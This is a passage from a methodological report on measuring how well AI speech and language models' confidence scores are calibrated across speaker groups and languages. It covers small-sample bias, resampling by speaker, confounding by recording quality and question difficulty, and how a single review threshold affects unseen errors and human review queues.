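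Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, call this folding. Even if a model is perfectly calibrated, the accuracy in a bin will land a little above or below the confidence by chance. The signed differences average out to zero over many samples, but the absolute ones can't. For a bin of n independent outputs with confidence p, the average absolute gap is roughly

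0.8 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

Even if a model is perfectly calibrated, chance produces an average gap between confidence and accuracy. At a confidence of 0.8, the gap is about 7 points for a bin of 20 words and 0.7 points for a bin of 2,000. With ten bins and gaps of this size in each, the expected calibration error (ECE) would be about 0.07 for a group with 200 words and 0.007 for a group with 20,000. Minority groups usually have less data, so a comparison that ignores sample size will tend to show worse calibration for them even when there is no real difference.

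This happens with real data. *Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis* (2023) cut a test set of images from light-skinned patients down to the size of the set from dark-skinned patients. Most calibration measures then differed significantly from their values on the full set of images from light-skinned patients, even though the model and patient group were the same.

The bias from small samples matters most when a model is nearly calibrated. Sadatsafavi and colleagues tested a well-calibrated model of deaths after heart attacks, and its estimated calibration error fell from 0.0130 with 500 patients to 0.0044 with 32,000. In Sabir and colleagues' study of gender bias, where the model was badly miscalibrated, ECE fell only from 0.263 with 50 sentences to 0.240 with 500.

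### Correcting the bias

The crudest remedy is to subsample every group to the size of the smallest one. This makes the bias roughly equal across groups but doesn't remove it, and it discards data.

Putting the same number of outputs in each bin avoids nearly empty bins. *KAISEN* (2026), which audits medical risk models, compared these equal-count bins with equal-width bins across 1,248 groups. The average ECE was 0.076 with equal-count bins and 0.069 with equal-width bins, and the groups ranked in nearly the same order. Equal-count bins are a useful check on whether a result depends on the binning, but they don't solve the problem of small samples.

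Smooth versions of ECE replace bins with a curve that estimates accuracy at each confidence level from outputs with similar confidence. The curve can still stray by chance from the diagonal, where accuracy equals confidence. In Sadatsafavi and colleagues' simulations of perfectly calibrated models, three common ways of drawing the curve gave average errors between 0.018 and 0.025, although the true error was zero.

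Debiased estimators correct each gap for the inflation caused by taking its absolute value. The plug-in method estimates this inflation and subtracts it. The inversion method finds the true gap that would, on average, produce the observed one. In the bin of 20 outputs at 0.8, the standard error is about 0.09. If the observed gap there is 10 points, the plug-in method reduces it to 8.8 points and the inversion method to 8.3. Inversion reduces an observed gap of 7 points or less to zero, because chance alone would produce a gap of about 7 points on average.

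In the simulations with perfectly calibrated models, a version of inversion that shrinks the whole curve by one factor removed 52% to 66% of the bias, more than any other method. For miscalibrated models, it sometimes corrected too much and made the typical error slightly larger, so reporting both the raw and the corrected figures seems sensible.

### The Brier score

The Brier score uses squares instead of absolute values. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better. Unlike ECE, it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets its best expected score only by giving the true probabilities. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference with a simulated model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.5 and is right half the time. Its ECE is 0, but its Brier score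 is 0.25, compared with 0 for a model that gives every right answer a confidence of 1 and every wrong answer a confidence of 0.

If all outputs in a bin have the same confidence, the Brier score splits exactly into three parts:

Brier = Σ_b (n_b / N)(conf(b) − acc(b))² − Σ_b (n_b / N)(acc(b) − acc)² + acc(1 − acc)

Here acc without a bin is the group's overall accuracy. The parts are the calibration loss, the resolution (how well confidence separates right outputs from wrong ones) and the uncertainty, which depends only on accuracy. These are the results for the four invented groups that were used earlier to separate errors, calibration and ranking:

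| | Calibration loss | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference group | 0 | 0.032 | 0.160 | 0.128 |
| More errors only | 0 | 0.032 | 0.160 | 0.128 |
| Worse calibration only | 0.054 | 0.032 | 0.160 | 0.182 |
| Worse ranking only | 0 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 |

The group with more errors has only 20% of its words right, compared with 80% for the reference group, but both have the same Brier score because uncertainty is the same at 20% and 80%. At 95% accuracy, uncertainty would be only 0.048. Brier scores can therefore differ between groups for reasons unrelated to calibration, so researchers should compare the calibration loss itself. Cllr has a similar problem in speaker verification, where it mixes calibration with ranking. Calibration loss is also biased upward in small samples, but its bias is easier to remove because squaring a noisy gap adds the noise's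 variance on average, which researchers can estimate and subtract.

### Counting speakers instead of words

A group's figures also need intervals that show how much they could vary with a different sample of speakers. Treating each word as an independent piece of evidence makes these intervals far too narrow, because a recogniser that mishears someone once will probably mishear them again. The usual correction is the design effect:

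design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

m is the number of words per speaker, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes for words from the same speaker. With 20 speakers, 500 words each and a correlation of only 0.02, the design effect is about 11, so the 10,000 words carry as much information as about 900 independent ones. If accuracy is 80%, the 95% margin of error is ±2.6 points, compared with ±0.8 if all the words were treated as independent.

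Recording the same speakers for longer adds little information. If each of the 20 speakers contributed 5,000 words, the 100,000 words would be about as informative as 990 independent ones. Recording 50 words from each of 200 speakers gives only 10,000 words, but these are about as informative as 5,000 independent ones.

A bootstrap by speaker accounts for this. Researchers draw speakers at random with replacement, keep all of each speaker's words, and recalculate the gap. They repeat this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap* (2019) used simulations to compare this kind of method with resampling single utterances. When utterances were strongly correlated, resampling them singly gave intervals less than half the correct width. *Modeling Dependent Structure for Utterances in ASR Evaluation* (2022)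 proposes a method for inferring from the data which recordings belong together when this isn't known.

Folding also affects each bootstrap sample, which shifts the interval for ECE upward. Sadatsafavi and colleagues point out that this interval can never include zero, even for a calibrated model. They suggest correcting the bias inside each bootstrap sample, but they haven't yet tested how well the resulting intervals work. Intervals for the signed gap aren't shifted upward by folding and can include zero.

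### What happened with Fair-Speech

Herron and colleagues recommend averaging each speaker's results before averaging the group's. Suppose four speakers say 100 words each and have a signed gap of 2 points, while a fifth says 600 words and has a gap of 12. Pooling the words gives 8 points, mostly because of the fifth speaker, but averaging by speaker gives 4. This works for signed gaps but not for ECE. One person's words are a very small sample, and because ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, random error would inflate every speaker's figure.

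They also estimate that a study needs about 35 speakers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference in WER, if speakers' WERs within each group have a standard deviation of 15 points. (The figure of 35 fits a two-sided test, but they describe a one-sided test, for which their formula gives 28.) Detecting a 5-point difference would take four times as many speakers. Fair-Speech has 180 Black and 124 white speakers, but only 22 Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander speakers and 17 Middle Eastern or North African speakers.

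Herron and colleagues tested three recognisers on Fair-Speech. At first, men appeared to have about twice the WER of women, and speakers aged 31 to 45 did worse than every other age group. Voices change little in middle age, so the age result suggested that the groups differed in some other way. For example, Black speakers in the dataset are disproportionately men. When the researchers compared only speakers who matched on every other recorded characteristic, the differences by age and gender were no longer significant, but Black speakers still had a higher WER.

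Matching also explained why native English speakers had seemed no easier to recognise than other people. Black native speakers had a higher WER than every other group on all three recognisers, which raised the average for native speakers. Veliche and colleagues had used a statistical model that allows for differences between individual speakers, but it still estimated men's WER to be 39% higher than women's because it didn't also adjust for ethnicity.

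The conclusion about age and gender is weaker than the one about ethnicity. Fair-Speech's categories form 336 possible combinations, with fewer than two speakers in each on average, so a real difference could easily fail to reach significance. The comparison also doesn't hold wording constant, because speakers answered prompts, such as how they would search for a song, in their own words. Ginjala and colleagues' tests of nine models on this dataset have the same limitation.

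Herron and colleagues also removed speakers whose WER was more than three standard deviations from the mean. This makes averages more stable, but in a calibration study it could remove the speakers whose words a recogniser gets wrong with high confidence. Researchers should therefore report results with and without the outliers.

### Overlapping groups and many comparisons

Dividing speakers into smaller, overlapping groups leaves fewer speakers in each group and requires more tests. In Herron and colleagues' study, Whisper had the highest word error rate on a subgroup of Native Hawaiian speakers, although it did much better on Native Hawaiian speakers overall than on Black speakers. The dataset included only 22 Native Hawaiian speakers, so the subgroup's result could be due to one or two people.

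Seven ethnic groups form 21 pairs. If a model treated them all alike, about one pair would still show a significant difference at the 5% level by chance. *KAISEN* corrects for this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × its rank / the number of tests. That result and all those before it count as significant. This keeps the expected share of false findings among the significant results to at most 5%, at least when the tests are independent or positively related. With 21 tests, if only one result is significant, its p-value must be below about 0.0024.

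*KAISEN* also reports the smallest difference that each comparison could reliably detect. A study of two groups like the one above, each with 20 speakers and 500 words per speaker, would have about a 75% chance of detecting a 5-point difference in signed gap, but would miss a 3-point difference almost two-thirds of the time. A non-significant result would therefore be poor evidence that the model is equally well calibrated for both groups.

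*Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) proposes a single figure for many overlapping groups. To calculate it, the method measures each group's miscalibration without bins, divides it by the noise expected if the model were perfectly calibrated, and reports the largest result, so small groups don't rank worst merely because they are noisy. But the figure measures the strength of the evidence for miscalibration, and a 1-point gap across 100,000 independent words can produce a higher figure than an 8-point gap across 100. Readers therefore also need the gaps themselves.

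A report on calibration by group should include:

- how researchers assigned people to groups, and how many speakers and outputs each group has;
- the unit, the source of the confidence score, and any speakers or recordings left out;
- the transcription rules for dialect grammar, fillers and repetitions, and how often transcribers disagreed for each group;
- each group's accuracy and, for speech, its deletion rate;
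- a reliability diagram for each group, with the number of outputs in every bin;
- the signed gap, and ECE before and after correction for small samples;
- AUROC or the parts of the Brier score, to show how well confidence ranks outputs;
- intervals from resampling speakers, both for each group and for the differences between groups;
- the number of comparisons, the correction for them, and the smallest difference that the study could have detected.

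## Does a gap show worse confidence, or harder recordings and questions?

Careful measurement can show that a model's confidence is less reliable for one group of speakers without showing why. The model's confidence scores may distinguish correct from incorrect outputs less well in that group's dialect. Or the group's recordings may have been noisier, or the speakers may have said things that are hard to recognise in any dialect. These causes are harder to separate because the model usually makes more errors for the group with less reliable confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) tends to rise with the error rate. AUROC doesn't depend directly on how many outputs are wrong, but it tends to fall on harder material.

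### The Princeville tapes

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) gives the best-known estimate of the racial gap, based partly on interviews recorded on cassette. Its recordings of Black speakers came from CORAAL, a growing collection whose contributors have used different equipment.

In *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024) ran Whisper on CORAAL recordings from six places. Its word error rate (WER) on single utterances was 56% in Princeville, a rural town in North Carolina where the interviewers had used tape, and 25% to 27% at two sites in Georgia where they had used digital recorders. The researchers also tested Whisper on 316 utterances by Black residents of Princeville from a documentary film with professional sound, and the WER was 29%.

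At face value, better equipment would remove almost the whole difference between Princeville and Georgia, though people may also speak differently to a film crew, and an editor may keep the clearest speech. Two other CORAAL sites give conflicting evidence on how much equipment matters. In Washington, DC, Whisper's WER on whole interviews was only about 2 points higher on tape (22.1%) than on digital recordings (19.8%), although those figures include the interviewers' speech. On the Lower East Side of Manhattan, where the interviewees had no microphone of their own, the WER was 26.6%, the highest after Princeville's.

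To see how much the language itself varied, Li and colleagues trained a small language model on the transcripts from each site and tested it on the others. Princeville's transcripts were the hardest to predict for every model trained elsewhere, and the Lower East Side's were the easiest. Poor recording is therefore a likely explanation for the errors on the Lower East Side. Princeville has both the most distinctive language and the tapes, so the corpus can't separate their effects, a problem Li and colleagues call "confounding by provenance". They still conclude that Whisper does worse on African American English (AAE). They made no statistical adjustment and tested no white speakers, so they can't say how much of the racial gap comes from recording.

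The original study holds up fairly well against this criticism. Dropping Princeville would shrink the gap but not close it, because the interviews with Black speakers in Washington were digital and still had a median WER of 31%, compared with 18% and 15% at the two Californian sites with white speakers. Koenecke and colleagues had also disclosed that Princeville was their only cassette site and judged that this was unlikely to affect their main results. A harder problem is that all the Black speakers lived in the East and all the white speakers in California.

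*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) avoided that problem by using speakers from one region who read the same word list under the same recording conditions. The average WER across four commercial systems from 2022 was 20% for African American speakers and 15% for white speakers, though IBM's system had no gap, at 21% for both. Each group had only four speakers, so one unusual voice could change these averages a lot. A word list also can't test for errors caused by dialect grammar.

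Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models*, checked a larger dataset, Fair-Speech, for the same confounding. They estimated how loud the speech in each recording was relative to the noise, and adjusted the error rates for it. Ethnicity still mattered in all 34 combinations of model and compression setting, and the ratio between the worst-served and best-served groups grew by 15% on average. (The 34 results share the same recordings, so they are far from independent, and the noise measure misses echo and distortion.)

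All of this concerns errors, not confidence, but anyone measuring calibration on CORAAL would face the same problem, since Huo and colleagues found that Whisper's ECE roughly doubled in loud noise. Confidence scores for Princeville's speakers could appear badly calibrated because of the tape recorder used to record them.

### How errors get into calibration

Even with identical recordings, a difference in accuracy can produce a difference in ECE. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, work out why. They compare models with one another, but the algebra also applies to one model and two groups of speakers. Let a be the accuracy, and suppose that every output has the same confidence q, which is too high. Then

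ECE = q − a

If a model gives every answer the same confidence q, and q is 0.95, its ECE is 0.05 for a group with 90% accuracy and 0.25 for a group with 70% accuracy. The Brier score, q² + a(1 − 2q), where a is accuracy, also gets worse as accuracy falls, as long as q is above 0.5.

More realistically, confidence averages μ₁ on right outputs and μ₀ on wrong ones. If groups A and B have the same spread of confidence on right outputs and the same spread on wrong ones, and the model is overconfident in every bin for both, then

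ECE_B − ECE_A = (a_A − a_B)(1 − μ₁ + μ₀)

For example, if μ₁ is 0.95, μ₀ is 0.80 and B's accuracy is 20 points lower, B's ECE is 0.17 higher.

If the groups' confidence also differs, comparing them at equal accuracy can even reverse the result. In this invented example, overconfidence is mean confidence minus accuracy, or aμ₁ + (1 − a)μ₀ − a:

| | Accuracy | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Overconfidence | Overconfidence at 60% accuracy |
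|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard variety | 90% | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| Dialect | 60% | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The model is more overconfident in the dialect than in the standard variety. But it is less sure of its wrong answers in the dialect, so if it made errors equally often in both, it would be more overconfident in the standard variety.

Reversals like this are common in real comparisons. Yang and colleagues compared larger models with smaller ones, and models with and without extended reasoning, on five sets of questions. The bigger a model's advantage in accuracy, the bigger its advantage in ECE tended to be (correlation −0.67). They then controlled for accuracy in three ways: keeping only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, reweighting one model's answers to match the other's accuracy, and having both models judge the same pool of answers.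 The model with the better raw ECE still had the better ECE under all three controls in only 28% of 120 cases. Reversals were much more common when accuracy differed by over 10 points, as it did between standard English and AAE in Zhou and colleagues' social science questions.

Yang and colleagues conclude that raw ECE isn't a fair way to compare models, but it may still be accurate for a group of speakers. A calibrated model has to lower its confidence when its accuracy falls. If its confidence on right answers and its confidence on wrong answers both stay the same, it hasn't lowered its overall confidence enough. In the table, a dialect speaker who trusts the scores expects 21 errors in 100 answers and gets 40.

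Reweighting can also make good calibration look bad. Suppose a model gives every answer in the standard variety a confidence of 0.9, and 90% are right. After reweighting to 70% accuracy, its ECE is 0.2, although 90% of the answers users see are still right. The reweighted figure is useful for comparing the confidence the model gives to right and wrong answers in each group, but it no longer measures whether answers given 0.9 confidence are right 90% of the time.

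### Sixteen African languages and English

The most thorough attempt to separate worse confidence from harder questions compares languages rather than dialects. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, Grimbly (2026) tested open language models on exam questions in English and 16 African languages, including Swahili, Hausa and Yoruba. The main test, AfriMMLU, has 500 four-option questions, professionally translated into each language. For the seven models in the main analysis, token probability had an AUROC of 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. Accuracy was about 69% in English and 35% in the African languages; guessing would give 25% in either case.

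Lower accuracy alone doesn't explain the AUROC gap. When Grimbly discarded correct English answers at random until the accuracies matched, the gap stayed the same, because AUROC doesn't depend on the share of correct answers.

It does depend on which questions are compared. Grimbly scored each English question's difficulty by how often other models got it wrong, once with up to 5,226 models from a public leaderboard and once with the other models in the study. Those scores allowed three kinds of adjustment:

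- Keep only the hardest English questions, adding easier ones until English accuracy matches African accuracy.
- Keep every English question, but give the hard ones more weight until the accuracies match.
- Sort the questions into ten groups by their difficulty in English, calculate AUROC for both sides within each group, and average the results.

| African AUROC minus English AUROC | Difficulty from leaderboard models | Difficulty from the other models tested |
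|---|---|---|
| All questions | −0.216 | −0.216 |
| Hardest English questions, all African questions | +0.015 | +0.024 |
| The same hardest questions in both | −0.046 | −0.062 |
| English reweighted towards hard questions | −0.001 | −0.048 |
| Equal English difficulty | −0.191 | −0.157 |

Matching accuracy almost removes the gap, but mainly by lowering the English AUROC. On the tenth of English questions that were hardest by the leaderboard's score, English AUROC was 0.54, below the African average of 0.60. This comparison selects questions that models tend to get wrong in English, where their confidence is least useful, but leaves the easy questions in the African-language set. On a second test, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the African languages were ahead by 0.10 in the same comparison.

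The ECE gap reverses for the same reason. On all questions, ECE was 0.19 higher in the African languages than in English. But ECE in the African languages was 0.09 lower than on the hardest English questions, because the models answered many of those English questions confidently and wrongly.

Comparing questions of equal difficulty in English leaves 54% to 91% of the gap, depending on the difficulty score and how the ten groups are weighted. This doesn't prove that confidence itself is worse in the African languages, because questions that are equally hard in English aren't equally hard for the model in Hausa. Even in the four easiest groups, accuracy in the African languages was about 50 points lower than in English. Across questions, accuracy in English and in the African languages had a correlation of only 0.35.

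The AUROC gap within each group also closely followed the accuracy gap, and shrank to about zero where the accuracies were equal. But the accuracies were equal only on questions so hard that both were near chance, where confidence ranks answers poorly in any language. Grimbly therefore leaves open whether the remaining gap arises because the models' confidence is weaker in African languages or because the questions are harder for them there. Dialects may be easier to study. GPT-4 Turbo still answered most social science questions correctly in AAE, so researchers could match AAE and standard English at an accuracy above chance, where confidence can still rank answers.

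When Grimbly had a program translate the African questions into English first, accuracy rose by 9 points and the gap at equal English difficulty shrank by about a quarter. So some of the gap seems to come from reading the language. Translation mistakes could account for some of the rest.

### What the gap costs

To show what these figures mean in practice, Grimbly calculated what share of African-language questions a model could answer, starting with those it was most confident about, before its error rate exceeded its error rate in English. The average was 7.6%, with a 95% interval of 5.1% to 10.4%. A person or another system would have to handle the rest.

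If the models had ranked all their right answers above their wrong ones, they could have answered 50.8% of the questions with 31% of their answers wrong, as in English. At 35% accuracy, that means 35 right answers and about 16 wrong ones for every 100 questions. Lower accuracy therefore accounts for about 49 points of the shortfall from 100%, and imperfect ranking for another 43. Recalibration can't recover those 43 points if it leaves the order of the answers unchanged.

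The 7.6% comes from a cut-off that Grimbly chose after seeing which answers were right. It also depends on the few answers with the highest confidence, so small changes in ranking can change it a lot. A real service would have to choose its cut-off in advance and could easily exceed the target error rate.

### Does adjustment remove an artefact or the harm?

Adjusting for difficulty can keep the effect of harder questions from being mistaken for a problem with one language. If confidence ranks answers just as badly on hard English questions, the model doesn't have a special problem with Hausa, and a developer who tries to fix its confidence in Hausa may be working on the wrong thing. The argument against adjusting is that Hausa speakers who ask the same questions as English speakers still get worse answers with less useful confidence scores.

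Which argument is right depends on what the adjustment removes. Matching the recordings in CORAAL on audio quality removes an effect of old cassette recorders, which customers phoning a bank don't use. But if one group of customers calls from noisier places, the noise affects the service they get. Adjusting for it helps a developer find the cause of the gap but doesn't improve the service for those customers.

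Grimbly's questions were the same in every language. Apart from translation errors, a question can only be "harder" in Hausa because the model is worse at Hausa, so adjusting for that difficulty can't show that the model serves Hausa speakers well. Ibrahim and Zaki, however, compared a task on Indian English with unrelated tasks. A raw gap between different tasks may have nothing to do with dialect, so some adjustment is essential before attributing it to dialect.

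Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even the best possible model can perform unequally when groups' data differ, so a gap alone doesn't prove that the model is at fault. They add that controlling for those differences can hide a model that fits one group badly. Suppose a speech recogniser was trained on few examples of "he be working" and gets it wrong whoever says it. If researchers compare only speakers who used the same grammar, the gap may vanish, even though AAE speakers use that grammar far more often and the developer should fix the lack of training data.

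The raw gap is the right measure of how unequally a model serves two groups today. Matching accuracy shows whether the model's confidence is worse than it is on English questions it gets wrong equally often. Comparing questions of equal English difficulty shows how much of the gap remains when the model gets no credit for having higher confidence on easy questions than on hard ones.

Even the raw gap can be misleading without the scores behind it. From the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to the 32-billion-parameter version, African AUROC improved from 0.575 to 0.631, but the gap widened because English AUROC improved more.

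Grimbly recommends reporting both the raw gap and a difficulty-adjusted one, and Pfohl and colleagues likewise recommend using controlled comparisons together with ordinary ones. For AfriMMLU, researchers could report a raw AUROC gap of 0.22 and a gap of 0.19 at equal English difficulty. They should also say which questions and which difficulty score they used, since other reasonable choices give an adjusted gap anywhere from 0.12 to 0.20. For speech, they could report the gap on all recordings and the gap on recordings of similar quality.

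## What happens when one confidence threshold decides what a person reviews?

Organisations often choose a confidence threshold, such as 0.9, use every model output that scores at least that high, and send the rest to a person. IELTS's *What automarking means for language test validity and integrity* says that many experts advocate this arrangement for marking language tests. Cambridge already used it in Linguaskill, a test of spoken English for learners, according to *Building a validity argument for the Speaking test* (Xu, Brenchley and colleagues, 2020). Software marks each test, but an examiner takes over if any of several warning signs appears. One sign is that the speech recogniser's confidence is below a threshold, such as 0.9.

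Cambridge's software alone gave the same grade as an examiner on 57% of 9,286 tests. With the thresholds in place, 96% of final grades matched an examiner's. Cambridge chose strict thresholds that sent a large proportion of tests to examiners, so much of that improvement probably comes from examiners' grades replacing the software's.

### A target that one group misses

Coverage is the share of cases that pass the threshold, and selective error is the share of those passed cases that are wrong. Suppose a company wants a selective error of at most 5% and gets these results with a threshold of 0.9:

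| | Cases | Passed | Coverage | Wrong among passed | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 9,000 | 6,300 | 70% | 189 | 3.0% |
| Group B | 1,000 | 600 | 60% | 90 | 15.0% |
| All | 10,000 | 6,900 | 69% | 279 | 4.0% |

The company meets its target, but B supplies 32% of the unseen errors from under 9% of the passed cases. A case from B is over four times as likely as one from A to end in an unseen error (9% against 2.1%), even though people review 40% of B's cases and only 30% of A's. If A's results stayed the same, B's selective error could reach 26% before the overall figure exceeded 5%.

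If the model were calibrated for B, at most about 10% of B's cases above 0.9 would be wrong. A selective error of 15% therefore means that the model is overconfident by at least 5 points on the B cases it passes. To discover this, the company would have to check a sample of passed cases from each group, which is the work the threshold was supposed to save.

### Right answers that wait for a person

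Underconfidence causes the opposite problem, because a group's correct outputs fall below the threshold and its members wait for a person. The share of cases affected is

correct but sent to a person = accuracy − coverage × (1 − selective error)

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time for each of two groups, and a person reviews every case that falls below one confidence threshold. In the first group, 70% of cases pass the threshold and 3% of those are wrong, so 22% of the group's cases go to a person even though the model's answer was right. In the second group, 40% pass and 2% of those are wrong, so 51% of cases are reviewed even though the answer was right. The second group has fewer unreviewed errors, but many more of its members wait for a person to check a correct answer.

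If a calibrated model is less accurate for a group, it should also be less confident for that group and send more of the group's cases to a person. Low coverage therefore doesn't always mean the model is underconfident. The group still gets slower service, but lowering the threshold would replace the delays with errors.

### Why raising the threshold may not help

A company that discovers B's errors might raise the threshold for everyone. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) showed in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* that this can widen the gap. They used five datasets in which models tend to learn misleading shortcuts. In one, the model looks for fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so the model can learn to look for the tube and miss the fluid in patients without one, who may still be undiagnosed. The other datasets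 involve hair colour in photographs, types of bird, toxic online comments, and whether one sentence follows from another.

As the threshold rose, the average accuracy of the remaining predictions improved on all five datasets. For the group with the lowest accuracy, it fell on the hair-colour photographs and both rose and fell on the birds, X-rays and comments. On the sentence pairs, that group's accuracy rose, but more slowly than other groups' did. When half of all predictions remained, it had risen from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them had grown from 12 points to 20.

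To explain this, Jones and colleagues give each prediction a margin, which is its confidence if it is right and minus its confidence if it is wrong. For a yes-or-no question, they measure confidence as ½ log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the chosen answer, so a model that is completely undecided has a confidence of 0. A threshold τ removes every prediction with a margin between −τ and τ. Then

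selective accuracy = P(margin ≥ τ) / [P(margin ≥ τ) + P(margin ≤ −τ)]

Here is what happens to three imaginary groups whose margins follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, when τ is 1 (a probability of about 0.88):

| Mean margin | Accuracy on all cases | Accuracy on passed cases | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 33% |

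In the last group, the model is wrong more often than right, and its wrong answers reach high confidence more often than its right ones, so the threshold lowers accuracy. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of symmetric curves, raising the threshold increases accuracy if accuracy starts above 50% and decreases it if accuracy starts below 50%.

They also compared each model with a hypothetical one that accepts the same total numbers of right and wrong predictions but picks them without regard to group. The real models did worse for the worst-performing group. To do at least as well, a model has to be unsure about that group's extra errors. If the group's error rate is three times everyone else's, the model's predictions for that group must be at least three times as concentrated around the point where it is completely undecided. Confident errors, such as a recogniser writing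 "he'll be" when the speaker said "he be", make this condition harder to meet.

None of the five datasets divides people by dialect or accent. Modern speech recognisers usually get well over half of the words right even for the groups with the highest error rates, so a higher threshold would probably help those groups, but less than it helps others. When Jones and colleagues trained models to do as well as possible on the worst group, accuracy became more equal and raising the threshold helped every group. But they looked only at accuracy and left unequal coverage to later research.

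### Unseen errors in Somali and Oromo

Vangala and Vangala (2026), in *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, report a case much like group B. They trained a lightweight classifier to sort news articles by topic in 16 languages used in Africa, and set one threshold for all of them so that the right topic would be among the model's candidates 90% of the time. An article skipped human review if it had only one candidate. The method met its target on average, but only 79.5% of the Somali articles that skipped review were labelled correctly.

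A second classifier, which labelled tweets by sentiment, did much worse on two languages that were missing from its training data. It labelled 9% of Oromo tweets without review, and 34% of those labels were right. For Tigrinya, the figures were 17% and 38%. Guessing among the three possible labels would be about as accurate.

Setting a separate threshold for each language reduced errors in the labels that passed but sent more text to human reviewers. Among Somali articles that passed, 94.4% of labels were now correct, but the share going to a person rose from 9.5% to 42.9%. For Oromo tweets, that share reached 97%. A newsroom with few Somali readers on staff could therefore have to choose between wrong labels and a long review queue.

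### The same requests in 51 languages

In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, the most detailed study of unequal coverage, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial services. Like Jev, these services choose from a list of options and return a probability for each. Each service received the same 1,000 written voice-assistant requests in 51 languages and had to identify what the user wanted from 59 options. The confidence threshold was 0.9.

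When asked for the time, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna chose the right option in English, Swahili and Javanese, but its confidence was 0.98 in English, 0.52 in Swahili and 0.30 in Javanese. With a single threshold between 0.52 and 0.98, only the English speaker would have got an automatic answer.

To see how common this is, Yao and colleagues took the requests that a service got right in both English and another language. They calculated how much more often the English version passed, and averaged the result over the 50 other languages. They had specified this measure in a written plan before sending the first request.

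| | gpt-6-luna | Microsoft-Decision-1 | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| English lead on requests right in both languages | 11.2 points | 11.7 points | 8.6 points |
| Coverage in English | 59% | 75% | 78% |
| Coverage in Swahili | 36% | 41% | 48% |
| Coverage in Javanese | 27% | 47% | 55% |
| Selective error in English | 5.1% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Highest selective error in any language | 8.1% | 7.0% | 8.2% |

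English had the highest coverage on all three services, but the size of its lead depended on the language. On gpt-6-luna, it led Japanese by 2 points and Javanese by 37. Lower accuracy in other languages explains only part of the difference. When Yao and colleagues recalculated coverage as if 75% of the answers in every language were correct, English still led the average language by 7 to 9 points.

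The requests that passed were rarely wrong in any language, so the harm here was unequal service and not hidden error. Microsoft's service, for example, had the right answer but fell short of the threshold for 33% of all Swahili requests, compared with 16% of English ones. Where a person handles such requests, Swahili speakers may wait longer. (Yao and colleagues didn't measure the delays.)

### Why calibration error missed the gap

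On gpt-6-luna, coverage was up to 32 points lower in other languages than in English, but no language's expected calibration error (ECE) differed detectably from English's. ECE was 4.0% in English and ranged from 2.2% to 5.7% across all the languages.

Two languages can have the same accuracy and ECE but different shares of answers that pass a threshold of 0.9, because ECE doesn't measure how many answers reach it. Suppose a model is right 78% of the time in both languages and has an ECE of zero in each. In the first, it gives half its answers a confidence of 0.95 and the other half 0.61, so half pass. In the second, it gives every answer 0.78, so none pass.

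That also limits what we can conclude from the comparison of correct answers. If gpt-6-luna is calibrated in Swahili, only about half of its answers at 0.52 confidence are right. Nobody can tell in advance that the answer about the time is one of them, so it is reasonable to send it to a person. The problem is that the model is less able to separate its right answers from its wrong ones in Swahili, which puts Swahili speakers at a disadvantage.

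Equal coverage would not be enough either. Yao and colleagues tested an older kind of classifier that had training data in all 51 languages. English led in coverage by only 1.8 points, but the classifier passed almost everything, including 91% of English requests. The error rate among the requests it passed reached 13.9% in Khmer.

The finding that passed cases were rarely wrong also depends on the task. When gpt-6-luna judged whether one sentence followed from another, 29% of the Urdu answers that passed were wrong, compared with 11% of the English ones. Fewer of the Urdu answers passed (47%, against 68% in English), so Urdu speakers would wait for a reviewer more often and still receive more errors that no reviewer had checked.

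### A separate threshold for each language

A threshold of 0.9 may be too strict for some languages and too lenient for others. Yao and colleagues therefore used half of the requests to find the lowest threshold for each language that kept selective error within 5%, then tested those thresholds on the other half. They repeated this with 200 random splits. Grimbly made a similar comparison for African languages, using each model's English error rate as the limit.

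English still had an advantage. Its average coverage on the three services was 58%, 81% and 87%, which was 17.3, 18.0 and 18.9 points above the average of the other languages. Separate thresholds can also make service worse for the people who already get the worst service. On gpt-6-luna, 8.1% of the Javanese requests that passed the 0.9 threshold were wrong, so meeting the 5% error target required a stricter threshold, which cut Javanese coverage from 27% to about 10%.

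These thresholds also missed the target about half the time on new requests, as one would expect from choosing the lowest threshold that meets it. A stricter procedure accepts a threshold only if there is good statistical evidence that it meets the target. With 500 labelled requests per language, it found a threshold in 87% of attempts for Microsoft's service and 78% for Perplexity's, but only 18% for gpt-6-luna. When it finds none, every request in that language goes to a person.

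### Translating the request first

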